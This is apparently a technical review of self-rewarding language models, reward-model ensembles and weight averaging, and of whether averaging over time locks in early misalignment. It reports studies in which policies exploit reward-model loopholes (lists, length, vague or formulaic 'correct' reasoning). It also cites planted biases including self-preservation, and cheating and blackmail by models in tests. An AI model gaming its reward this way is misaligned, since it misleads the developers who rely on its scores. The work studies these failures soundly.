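Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use successive versions to write answers instead of judging them. As a self-rewarding model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. In the ordinary loop with Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The direction of a DPO update is the difference between two gradients,

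$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^-\mid x),$$

and this difference approaches zero as the internal representations of the two answers become alike.

To keep the answers distinct, the method takes seven answers from the current model and seven from the initial one, and the current model scores them all. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen, often from the initial model, becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary next-generation model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces it. The current model then trains again on the improved pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

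*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares two rounds of its method with four of the ordinary loop, because each round of its method trains two models. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, not adjusted for length, was 29.44 per cent with this method and 19.69 per cent with the ordinary loop. With Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was less than one percentage point. A later version of the abstract also reports benefits for online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

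Most of the gain came from using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. Four rounds of this without the next-generation model reached 29.06 per cent. Adding the next-generation model made more difference to the length-adjusted win rate, raising it from 25.73 to 27.94 per cent.

The method preserves the contrast between answers but doesn't test whether the judge is right, because the current model does all the scoring. If that model overrated flattery, it could reject the initial model's plainer answers, and the sharper contrast would teach flattery more effectively. Both the ordinary loop and the new method improved markedly when an external judge with 13 billion parameters replaced the model as its own judge.

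## Are averaged reward models harder to exploit?

The self-rewarding loops in the previous section ran for at most five rounds, and a judge that stays reliable for that long can still fail under longer optimisation. When separately trained reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores or weights usually delays this failure and has sometimes prevented it. In the closest test of averaging reward models over time, the average worked about as well as the newest model alone.

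### Overoptimisation

Researchers call this failure overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage of training at which the true score falls as the learned score rises.

Detecting exploitation requires a true score, and paying people to rate answers throughout a training run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. The large model labelled pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and a policy trained to raise the smaller model's score. The large model also scored the policy's answers during training, and these scores were used only as a reference, never to train the policy.

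They compared the two scores as the policy moved away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero for the untrained policy and grows as the policy favours answers that it would once have found improbable. The reference score rose roughly with the square root of $D$ and then fell, even though the learned score was still improving. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the fall but did not prevent it.

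Early in training, most answers that score higher really are better. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, the remaining ways to raise the score increasingly exploit errors in the reward model. The policy's answers also become less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model makes more errors.

Nearly all the experiments below use another model to judge the final policy. They provide evidence about whether a reward model keeps tracking the judging model's preferences when a policy is optimised against it, but they don't directly show whether the policy keeps the values its developers intended.

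### One dissenting model or none

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores. If $R_i(a)$ is the score that model $i$ of $k$ gives to answer $a$, the combined score can be the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar R = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

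The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the three rules, with $\lambda=0.5$, to invented scores for a good answer and for two bad answers that each exploit a loophole.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Loophole that fools four models | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.0 | −1 | 1.0 |
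| Loophole that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.48 |

A policy trained on the mean would learn both loopholes. The other two rules rank the first loophole below the good answer, because one model's low score is enough to lower the result. None of the rules catches the second loophole, and the penalty hardly changes its score because the models' scores for it barely differ.

Adding more models of the same kind would not help with the second loophole. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of an ever larger ensemble still ends up with any bias the members share.

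Both cautious rules have drawbacks. Taking the lowest score relies entirely on the most pessimistic model for each answer, which in a checkpoint ensemble might just be the least trained one. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores in the table by ten would divide the variances by a hundred, and with the same $\lambda$ the first loophole would score 0.28 and the good answer only 0.198.

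Taking the lowest score is also risky because absolute scores from reward models trained on pairs have no fixed meaning. If one model's scores for a question all happened to be ten points lower than the others', that model would decide every minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the loss,

$$\eta\,\big(R(a^+)+R(a^-)\big)^2,$$

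which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Checkpoints of a reward model would probably need the same treatment.

### Ensembles of separately trained reward models

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion weights against reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion weights. A reference model with 7 billion weights labelled the training pairs. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, but differed in the random starting weights of their scoring layer and in the order of the data. Five checkpoints of one run would also share those starting weights and that order, so they would probably have more errors in common.

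They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and only the highest-scoring one is kept. This optimizes against the reward model, as reinforcement learning does, but doesn't change the policy's weights. The divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even 12,500 answers per question gave only 8.4, far less than long reinforcement learning runs can reach.

With the 44-million-weight reward models, ensembles improved the final reference score over single models by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Using the lowest score or the penalised mean led to no overoptimisation, but using the plain mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy, as one might expect from the first loophole in the table.

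In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. This penalty subtracts a multiple of the log-ratio in the formula for $D$ from the reward, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. With either cautious rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to reduce its performance.

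Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an ensemble's members share a pretrained model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed, which also determined which part of the text corpus each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task's preference data. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

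The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy at picking the better summary was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the summaries the other had chosen.

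The next table shows how often the summary chosen by the largest reward models beat one from the original policy. The ensembles use the mean score.

| Scoring | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0 |

Separate fine-tuning alone gave less than half the gain from separate pretraining. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run have even more in common than separately fine-tuned models do. The most effective ensemble in the table is also the least practical, because a developer could hardly pretrain a frontier model five times just to obtain five judges.

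In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger reference model fell most often with single reward models and least often with the separately pretrained ensembles. It also fell in many cases with the fine-tuned ensembles. The reference model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which did not have that training, showed more reward hacking.

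Some loopholes worked on every member of the ensemble. When the policy was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality. They became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy, presumably because a vaguer summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

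Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by where the models disagree. Small differences in training change how the models rate answers near the boundary between better and worse. Far from the training data, all the models extend the same pattern in the same direction, so they give similar, confident scores to answers that none of them has learned to rate. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those answers.

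### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of separately fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The fine-tuning runs all derive from the same pretrained model, which keeps the weights close enough to average, but they differ in data order, learning rate and dropout. They can also start from different checkpoints of the earlier stage in which the model learned to write summaries.

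The researchers also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which requires training only one model. They averaged the checkpoints from 8,000 and 10,000 steps, and the result was less accurate on summaries unlike those in the training data than averages of models from separate runs. They attribute this to early checkpoints being less accurate and late ones being too similar, so that no choice of checkpoints gives both accuracy and variety. The comparison involved only two checkpoints and measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how well averaged checkpoints would withstand a policy that trains against them.

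A simplified calculation in *WARM* suggests what averaging weights does to the quirks of individual runs. Suppose the reward model has two layers, one that detects features of an answer and one that turns them into a score. Each run learns to use a given feature with probability $p$, and a run that doesn't use it has zeros for it in both layers. Averaging the outputs of many runs then gives the feature a weight of $p$. Averaging the weights multiplies the average detector by the average scoring weight, which gives

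$$p \times p = p^2.$$

A feature that 90 per cent of runs use keeps a weight of 0.81, while one that 30 per cent use drops to 0.09. The common feature therefore has nine times the influence of the rare one when weights are averaged, compared with three times when outputs are averaged. A feature that every run uses has $p=1$ and keeps its full weight, whether it reflects quality or a loophole.

An experiment by Ramé and colleagues supports this. They reversed a quarter of the training labels and found that averaging weights reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than averaging outputs did, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. The reversals were random, so each run memorised them differently. Averaging weights offers no such protection when the preference labels are consistently biased in one direction.

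For the main test, the researchers trained policies to summarise online posts, using labels from a large language model instead of humans. The same model later judged the policies. A policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Because the judge had also produced the labels, the result shows that averaging kept the policy closer to that judge's preferences, but it would not reveal a loophole in the judge itself.

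Averaging mainly delayed overoptimisation rather than preventing it. A separate, larger reward model scored the policies throughout training. Its scores eventually fell in these runs, but they fell later when the reward averaged more models. Going from six models to ten delayed the decline without improving the best result, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. Averaging weights also worked better than averaging outputs, but the researchers compared the two methods with only two models each because of the cost of running larger output ensembles.

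### Later comparisons

If averaging mainly delays the decline, its apparent benefit depends on when the models are compared. Coste and colleagues report gains in final scores, but by the end of a run, a policy trained against a single reward model may already be well past its best point. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report the best point instead in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They trained a 3-billion-weight policy against reward models with 8 billion weights and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's.

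| Reward | Step with the best win rate | Best win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3 |
| Mean of five with penalty | 896 | 47.8 |

All three ensembles kept the policy improving for 40 per cent longer, but none produced a clearly better policy. An ensemble would therefore have added almost nothing for a developer who could measure true quality and stop at the right moment, but it would have given other developers more time before the policy started getting worse.

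In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the five models disagreed about as much on ordinary conversations as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. This is a weakness in the penalty, because disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar material. Their own method trains one reward model to output a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, and lowers the reward when that range overlaps heavily with the ranges for other answers. It reached a win rate of 54.7 per cent at step 960.

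Later work has also used WARM as a baseline. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B with their own method, which penalises a change inside the policy network that tends to accompany reward hacking. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policy with policies trained in other ways. The table gives the percentage of comparisons their method won minus the percentage it lost, so a lower number means a stronger competing method.

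| Rival method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean with penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |
| One reward model with a KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |

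Every form of averaging improved on the single reward model. WARM did about as well as the cautious ensembles, although it needs only one model to score an answer. But the ordinary KL penalty was on average as effective as any of these methods, and much more effective on harmlessness. The methods were compared indirectly, through a common opponent, and small differences between their average results mean little.

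### Averaging reward models over successive rounds

All these ensembles combine reward models trained in parallel on the same preferences. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) instead tested reward models from successive rounds of iterated training. In each round, the developer collects new preferences on the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model, and improves the policy against it.

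Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reference model with 7 billion parameters marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the preferences, always starting from the same base model, and trained the policy against the reward for 6,000 steps. They measured the reference score on 2,000 other instructions every 300 steps, and repeated nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

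They varied how information passed from one round to the next. Each new reward model could learn from the latest preferences, all the preferences so far, or a sample of them no larger than one round's worth. The policy's reward could come from the latest model, the mean or lowest score of all the models so far, or a single model with their averaged weights. The policy could start each round from its original weights, its weights from the previous round, or weights in between.

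In the first round, the policy overoptimised so badly that the reference score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original weights each round, the reference score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, with every method of combining preferences. The learned and reference scores moved closer together each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

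Averaging reward models across rounds added little benefit. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores, averaging their weights and using only the latest model gave similar results, apart from some differences at moderate divergence. Training one reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200.

One plausible reason is that averaging dilutes what the newest model has learned. Suppose the third policy discovers a loophole, and the reference model marks down answers that exploit it. Only the fourth reward model trains on these corrections. If it gives such an answer −1 while the three older models still give it 4, the mean is 2.75, and the answer may again score higher than a good one. Training one model on the pooled preferences instead lets it learn from every correction.

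Pooling also gives the reward model more data, about four times as much by the last round. The equal-sized sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest preferences alone, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from the additional data.

The ranking of the methods changed with reward-model size. With 160 million weights instead of 70 million, taking the mean or the lowest score improved more than the other methods, and by the fourth round both came close to matching the result of pooling all the preferences. This is the most encouraging result for averaging reward models over time, but the larger models are still tiny by current standards, and Wolf and colleagues did not test whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

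Averaging should have worked better in this experiment than it would with a checkpoint ensemble. Each reward model came from a fresh fine-tuning run on answers from a different policy, so the models' errors were probably less alike than those of neighbouring checkpoints. Each round also added new labels from the reference model, which stood in for human annotators. A judge trained on its own judgments would not receive those corrections.

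Better reward models did not repair a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean reference score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers were much less varied, so reinforcement learning had few better ones to reward.

The intermediate option started each round from an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, updated once per round. Policies that started from this average improved steadily in most runs, and improved more with the larger reward model. But the most severely overoptimised runs did not recover, because the average kept part of the damage in every later starting point. Returning to the original weights was the most reliable choice, though it discarded the policy's progress after each round, so all the improvement had to come through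 the reward model.

### Several judges without an answer key

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) computed rewards without outside labels. A language model acts as the judge. It reads a question and an answer and is asked whether the answer is correct, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own answers to school mathematics problems, so the judge changed as the policy trained. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the true answers.

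When the researchers extended the training, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had learned to write formulaic reasoning that claimed to be correct, and the judge tended to accept the claim.

They then averaged the verdicts of four judges. One was the policy itself. The others were frozen models from three different developers, so these judges had much less in common than the checkpoints of one run. The combined reward was

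$$r = \frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is judge $j$'s probability of "Yes". Averaging logarithms gives a dissenting judge extra influence. If three judges say 0.9 and the fourth says 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but this reward is the same as if all four had said 0.29.

The reward curve became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again learned empty patterns of reasoning, this time ones that most of the judges accepted. The smoother curve might have reassured a developer who was watching only the reward.

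Freezing the judge did not reliably help either. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base worked about as well as the version that changed with the policy, but accuracy under two other frozen judges peaked and then declined. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, saw stable training with fixed labels. The policy cannot change the final answer given by a fixed label, but a frozen judge scores each new response, so training can keep moving the policy toward whatever text the judge scores highly.

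The collapse did not occur when Rentschler and Roberts showed a single judge the correct answers to some of the questions. Accuracy stayed level throughout the longer run when the judge saw answers to 10 per cent of them, and declined only slightly when it saw 1 per cent.

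## Can averaging over time lock in early misalignment?

Averaging over time preserves what a model learned early, whether or not it was worth preserving. The worry that it could lock in misalignment rests on three premises:

1. A model's early judgments carry a bias, such as a slight preference for flattering answers.
2. Later training signals derive from those judgments and pass the bias on.
3. Averaging gives new corrections little weight in the signals that follow.

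If all three conditions hold, the bias can outlast corrections that would otherwise have removed it. Averaging can cause this just by slowing the bias's removal, without creating or strengthening it. Training eventually ends, and the developer then releases the model with whatever bias remains.

By the same reasoning, averaging helps when the bias arrives later. If a judge starts out fair and turns lenient after 5,000 steps, its old checkpoints are more reliable, and a teacher that still resembles them will slow the student's drift towards leniency. Whether averaging protects or harms a model's values therefore depends largely on when they go wrong.

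### How long a correction takes

The two equations that described drift earlier can also describe a correction. Let $x_t$ now be the student's bias and $y_t$ the teacher's, both starting at 1. In place of the constant push, an outside signal such as human labels removes a fraction $k$ of the student's bias at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(y_t - x_t) - k\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + c\,(x_t - y_t).$$

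The student still moves towards the teacher at rate $a$, and the teacher follows the student at rate $c$, which is 1 minus the decay. The table uses $a=0.1$ and $k=0.02$.

| Teacher | Steps for the bias to shrink to 37% | Student's bias after 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Updated, $c=0.01$ | about 640 | 54% | 0.8% |
| Updated, $c=0.001$ | about 6,000 | 80% | 51% |
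| Frozen | never | 83% | 83% |

With a frozen teacher, the student's bias settles where the pull towards the teacher cancels the correction, so $a(1-x)=kx$. This gives $x = a/(a+k)$, or 83 per cent. With a slowly updated teacher, the student's bias quickly falls to about 85 per cent, then declines slowly over the step counts in the table. During this slow decline, it stays about a sixth below the teacher's. At $c=0.001$, the teacher closes a thousandth of this gap at each step, so it loses about one part in 6,000 of its bias per step.

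Without correction ($k=0$), the student and the teacher have the same bias from the start, so the bias never fades.

With $a=0.1$ and $c=0.001$, the teacher slowed harmful drift about a hundredfold in the earlier calculation. Here it slows the correction about 120-fold, so it resists good and bad changes almost equally. The teacher preserves all of an initial bias if nothing corrects it, but it removes about 99 per cent of a later, one-off fault that appears only in the student. If the student's bias jumps to 1 while the teacher's is 0, and nothing pushes it further, both settle at $c/(a+c)$, or about 1 per cent of the jump.

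The table also shows why short experiments could miss lock-in. After 300 steps, about the length of many of the language-model runs described earlier, the slower updated teacher leaves almost as much bias as the frozen one.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, derive an equivalent result for training that combines rewards from an answer key with imitation of a teacher. If imitation has a weight of $\lambda$ relative to the reward, and the teacher's target differs from the best solution by $b$, training settles at a distance of

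$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b$$

from the best solution. With $\lambda=5$, the ratio of $a$ to $k$ above, this is again 83 per cent of the teacher's error. The derivation treats $b$ as constant, which fits a frozen teacher better than the EMA teacher that the researchers used. They also point out that if an EMA teacher and its student come to agree more, the student may have learned from the teacher, or the teacher may have inherited the student's mistakes.

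The proposed remedy is to rely on the teacher less as the student improves, by having the student imitate the teacher only on questions where all the student's sampled answers are wrong. With 16 answers per question, that happens 18.5 per cent of the time when the student's success rate is 10 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent when it is 30 per cent. Average accuracy across four scientific subjects was 70.31 per cent with this method, compared with 56.67 per cent for reinforcement learning without a teacher. This shows that the teacher was useful, but it doesn't measure how much harm a permanent teacher would have done, or any effect on the student's values.

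The loss for imitating a teacher can't correct the teacher's errors, because it measures only the distance between student and teacher. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out that swapping which of two answers counts as correct leaves this distance unchanged, even though the same training now does harm instead of good. A student that converges quickly has copied the teacher's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

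### Self-reward and the starting preference

When a model rewards itself, $k$ is zero unless its own judgments happen to point towards the truth. He and colleagues, who found that such training can collapse, also analysed what it converges to. In their analysis of majority voting, a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the current one. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best new model under this objective gives it the probability

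$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Each full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. In the earlier example, the model wrongly said six times out of ten that 360 has 12 divisors. With $\beta=1$, three full updates would raise that share from 60 per cent to 80, then 92, then 97 per cent.

He et al. prove that repeated updates concentrate all the probability on the initial majority answer, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. They checked both assumptions in experiments, but the first already rules out self-correction, so the theorem is more informative about the speed of lock-in than about whether it will occur. A probability that rises at every step could also level off below 1, so convergence depends on the updates being large enough.

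In experiments that don't rely on a fixed majority, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confident responses. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The lock-in did not always spread to other questions. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two unseen problems it had previously failed. Another run used 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. After about 100 steps every label was wrong, yet scores on two separate mathematics competitions improved. All these results concern accuracy. A preference for flattery may spread more readily than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, because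 it could affect answers on any subject.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, published in January 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over successive rounds, and describes this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The measure of a poor start is

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*_0\mid x)}\right],$$

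where $y^*_0$ is the starting model's own most likely answer to question $x$. A model that always gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.5 has $\kappa_0=2$, and one that gives it 0.01 has $\kappa_0=100$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the chance that the model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of $B/(\gamma\delta\sqrt n)$, with

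$$B = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,s^{-(T-1)}, \qquad s = \sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's two most likely answers, and $c$ (unrelated to the teacher's rate above) is the lowest probability of the model's most likely answer across all questions and rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and $c=0.01$, $s$ is about 3.3, and the second term of $B$ shrinks by that factor each round.

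The starting model's uncertainty fades over the rounds, but its bias remains. Since the reward is the model's own log-probability, the "optimal" answer is the one to which the model already gives the highest probability. With unlimited data, each round raises every probability to some power above 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. If the power is 2, an answer with a probability of 0.6 against a single rival goes to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 in three rounds. The most likely answer never changes, as in He and colleagues' theorem.

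Even the claim about uncertainty is weaker than it looks. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting one, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the fading term is never larger than the one that remains. A very uncertain starting model makes $c$ small, which raises the bound no matter how many rounds follow.

### When the correction carries the bias

An outside signal corrects a bias only if it opposes that bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* how a model's own answers can turn an impartial rater's preferences into support for a bias. They chose a bias that is easy to count, the use of the word "AI". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that when a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not, each about half the time.

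GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word 79.4 per cent of the time. But the model's better answers were the ones that mentioned AI. In 41 per cent of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.12 per cent only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

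A preference label records which answer is better but not why, so the reward model learned to favour mentions of AI as well as quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19 to 100 per cent.

Nine other planted biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation, also became more common when Hahm and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers instead of training the model further. The effect came from the link between bias and quality. With the word "AI", a weak link still raised the share of biased answers from 11 to 33 per cent, but a negligible link did not raise it.

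Averaging the weights of separately trained reward models, a method called WARM, did not help. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers with the planted word rose faster with WARM than with InfoRM or RRM, two other designs meant to prevent reward hacking. It reached 100 per cent with WARM, and peaked at 59 per cent with InfoRM and 67 per cent with RRM.

WARM may have amplified the bias faster because it improved the policy faster. As judged by GPT-4.1, the policy trained with WARM beat the original more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for InfoRM and 70 per cent for RRM. When the three reward models only selected among finished answers, bias and quality rose almost equally with each. An ordinary reward model also ended at 100 per cent. The clearest conclusion is that averaging gave no protection, as the earlier calculation for WARM predicts when every reward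 model learns from the same skewed pairs.

This evidence about lock-in is indirect because the comparison with WARM used a word rather than a value, the bias was deliberate, and WARM averaged parallel training runs instead of checkpoints from different times.

Hahm and colleagues also retrained the reward model in each of five rounds on all the preferences collected so far. The bias spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, but much more slowly by the fifth. The improved policy used the word in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained it, and it no longer indicated quality. Response quality also rose more slowly in that round. Averaging the reward models from all five rounds would probably have worked worse, because it would have kept the early models, which had learned the link between the word and quality most strongly.

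The people who provide corrections can also absorb the model's bias. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people and an AI system that learn from one another. Each person makes noisy observations of a quantity and consults the AI, whose estimate combines everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

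Suppose there are $N-1$ people, the AI gives their stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and they give the AI's a weight of $\lambda_2$. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the group never reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private beliefs, which always approach the truth. It must mean the beliefs they hold after consulting the AI.)

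In this model, confidence grows geometrically, while each round of observations adds the same amount of new evidence. Later observations therefore count for less and less, and the group settles on a value that depends mostly on the earliest ones. An EMA instead gives its oldest inputs the least weight. But even an average with a short memory can preserve an old belief when later inputs derive from earlier ones.

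The empirical evidence is mixed. In simulations with 100 language-model agents, opinions on four controversial topics converged towards one extreme or the other. Qiu and colleagues also analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and found that users' messages on moral, political and religious subjects tended to become less varied after the underlying model changed. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline, but only two results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The study concerns values, but in a human population, and it involves no averaged teacher.

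### When a model's values form

Whether a bias counts as early depends on when averaging begins. Developers usually train a pretrained model on example conversations first, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then use preference labels or reinforcement learning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during both stages. The study put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion to checkpoints of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed.

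Most changes came early in training. When Llama-3-3B was trained on real conversations with ChatGPT, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training steps. With synthetic instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the model became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral.

Later training on standard preference data mostly preserved these opinions. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced on immigration. They suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets expressed much the same values, so they created pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. With these pairs, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 53 points when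 the model already leaned that way, but when the labels opposed the model's leaning, it moved the model only part of the way towards them.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, moved support by no more than 2 points in either case. The researchers attribute this to its penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Much like the frozen teacher in the table, the reference model holds the student near its starting values, good or bad. This is some of the best direct evidence about values for the third premise, though the reference model was frozen, not averaged.

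The pattern also appears in large commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2026) compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The two groups had very similar scores in tests of moral dilemmas, responses to harmful requests, and cheating on a programming task. Gemini's tendency to cheat was therefore mostly in place before reinforcement learning. The team warns that the result may not apply to other model families or future versions.

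Early traits can also be hard to prevent. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. One trait it examines is blackmail in a highly contrived test.

If a model's values are largely settled before it starts judging its own answers, an EMA teacher used in that later stage starts with those values. A developer could lower the decay to let corrections through faster, but the expansion of the moving average showed that no choice of decay would by itself remove the original bias.

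How easily later training removes a preference depends on the method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers to survey questions ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning with roughly balanced answers brought every version back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation with balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and shifting the most partisan ones took a clear majority of opposing answers.

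Lock-in can occur without averaging. Once the training included group relative policy optimisation, no mixture of answers could return some versions to the middle. A model learns very little from this algorithm when it gives the same answer nearly every time, so $k$ can be close to zero even when the outside labels are good.

Liu and colleagues also found that preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data. They had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired their teachers' leanings in every combination of test, teacher and student. This supports the second premise, since a developer can't stop students from inheriting a teacher's bias just by restricting the teacher to neutral subjects.

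### Misalignment that arrives later

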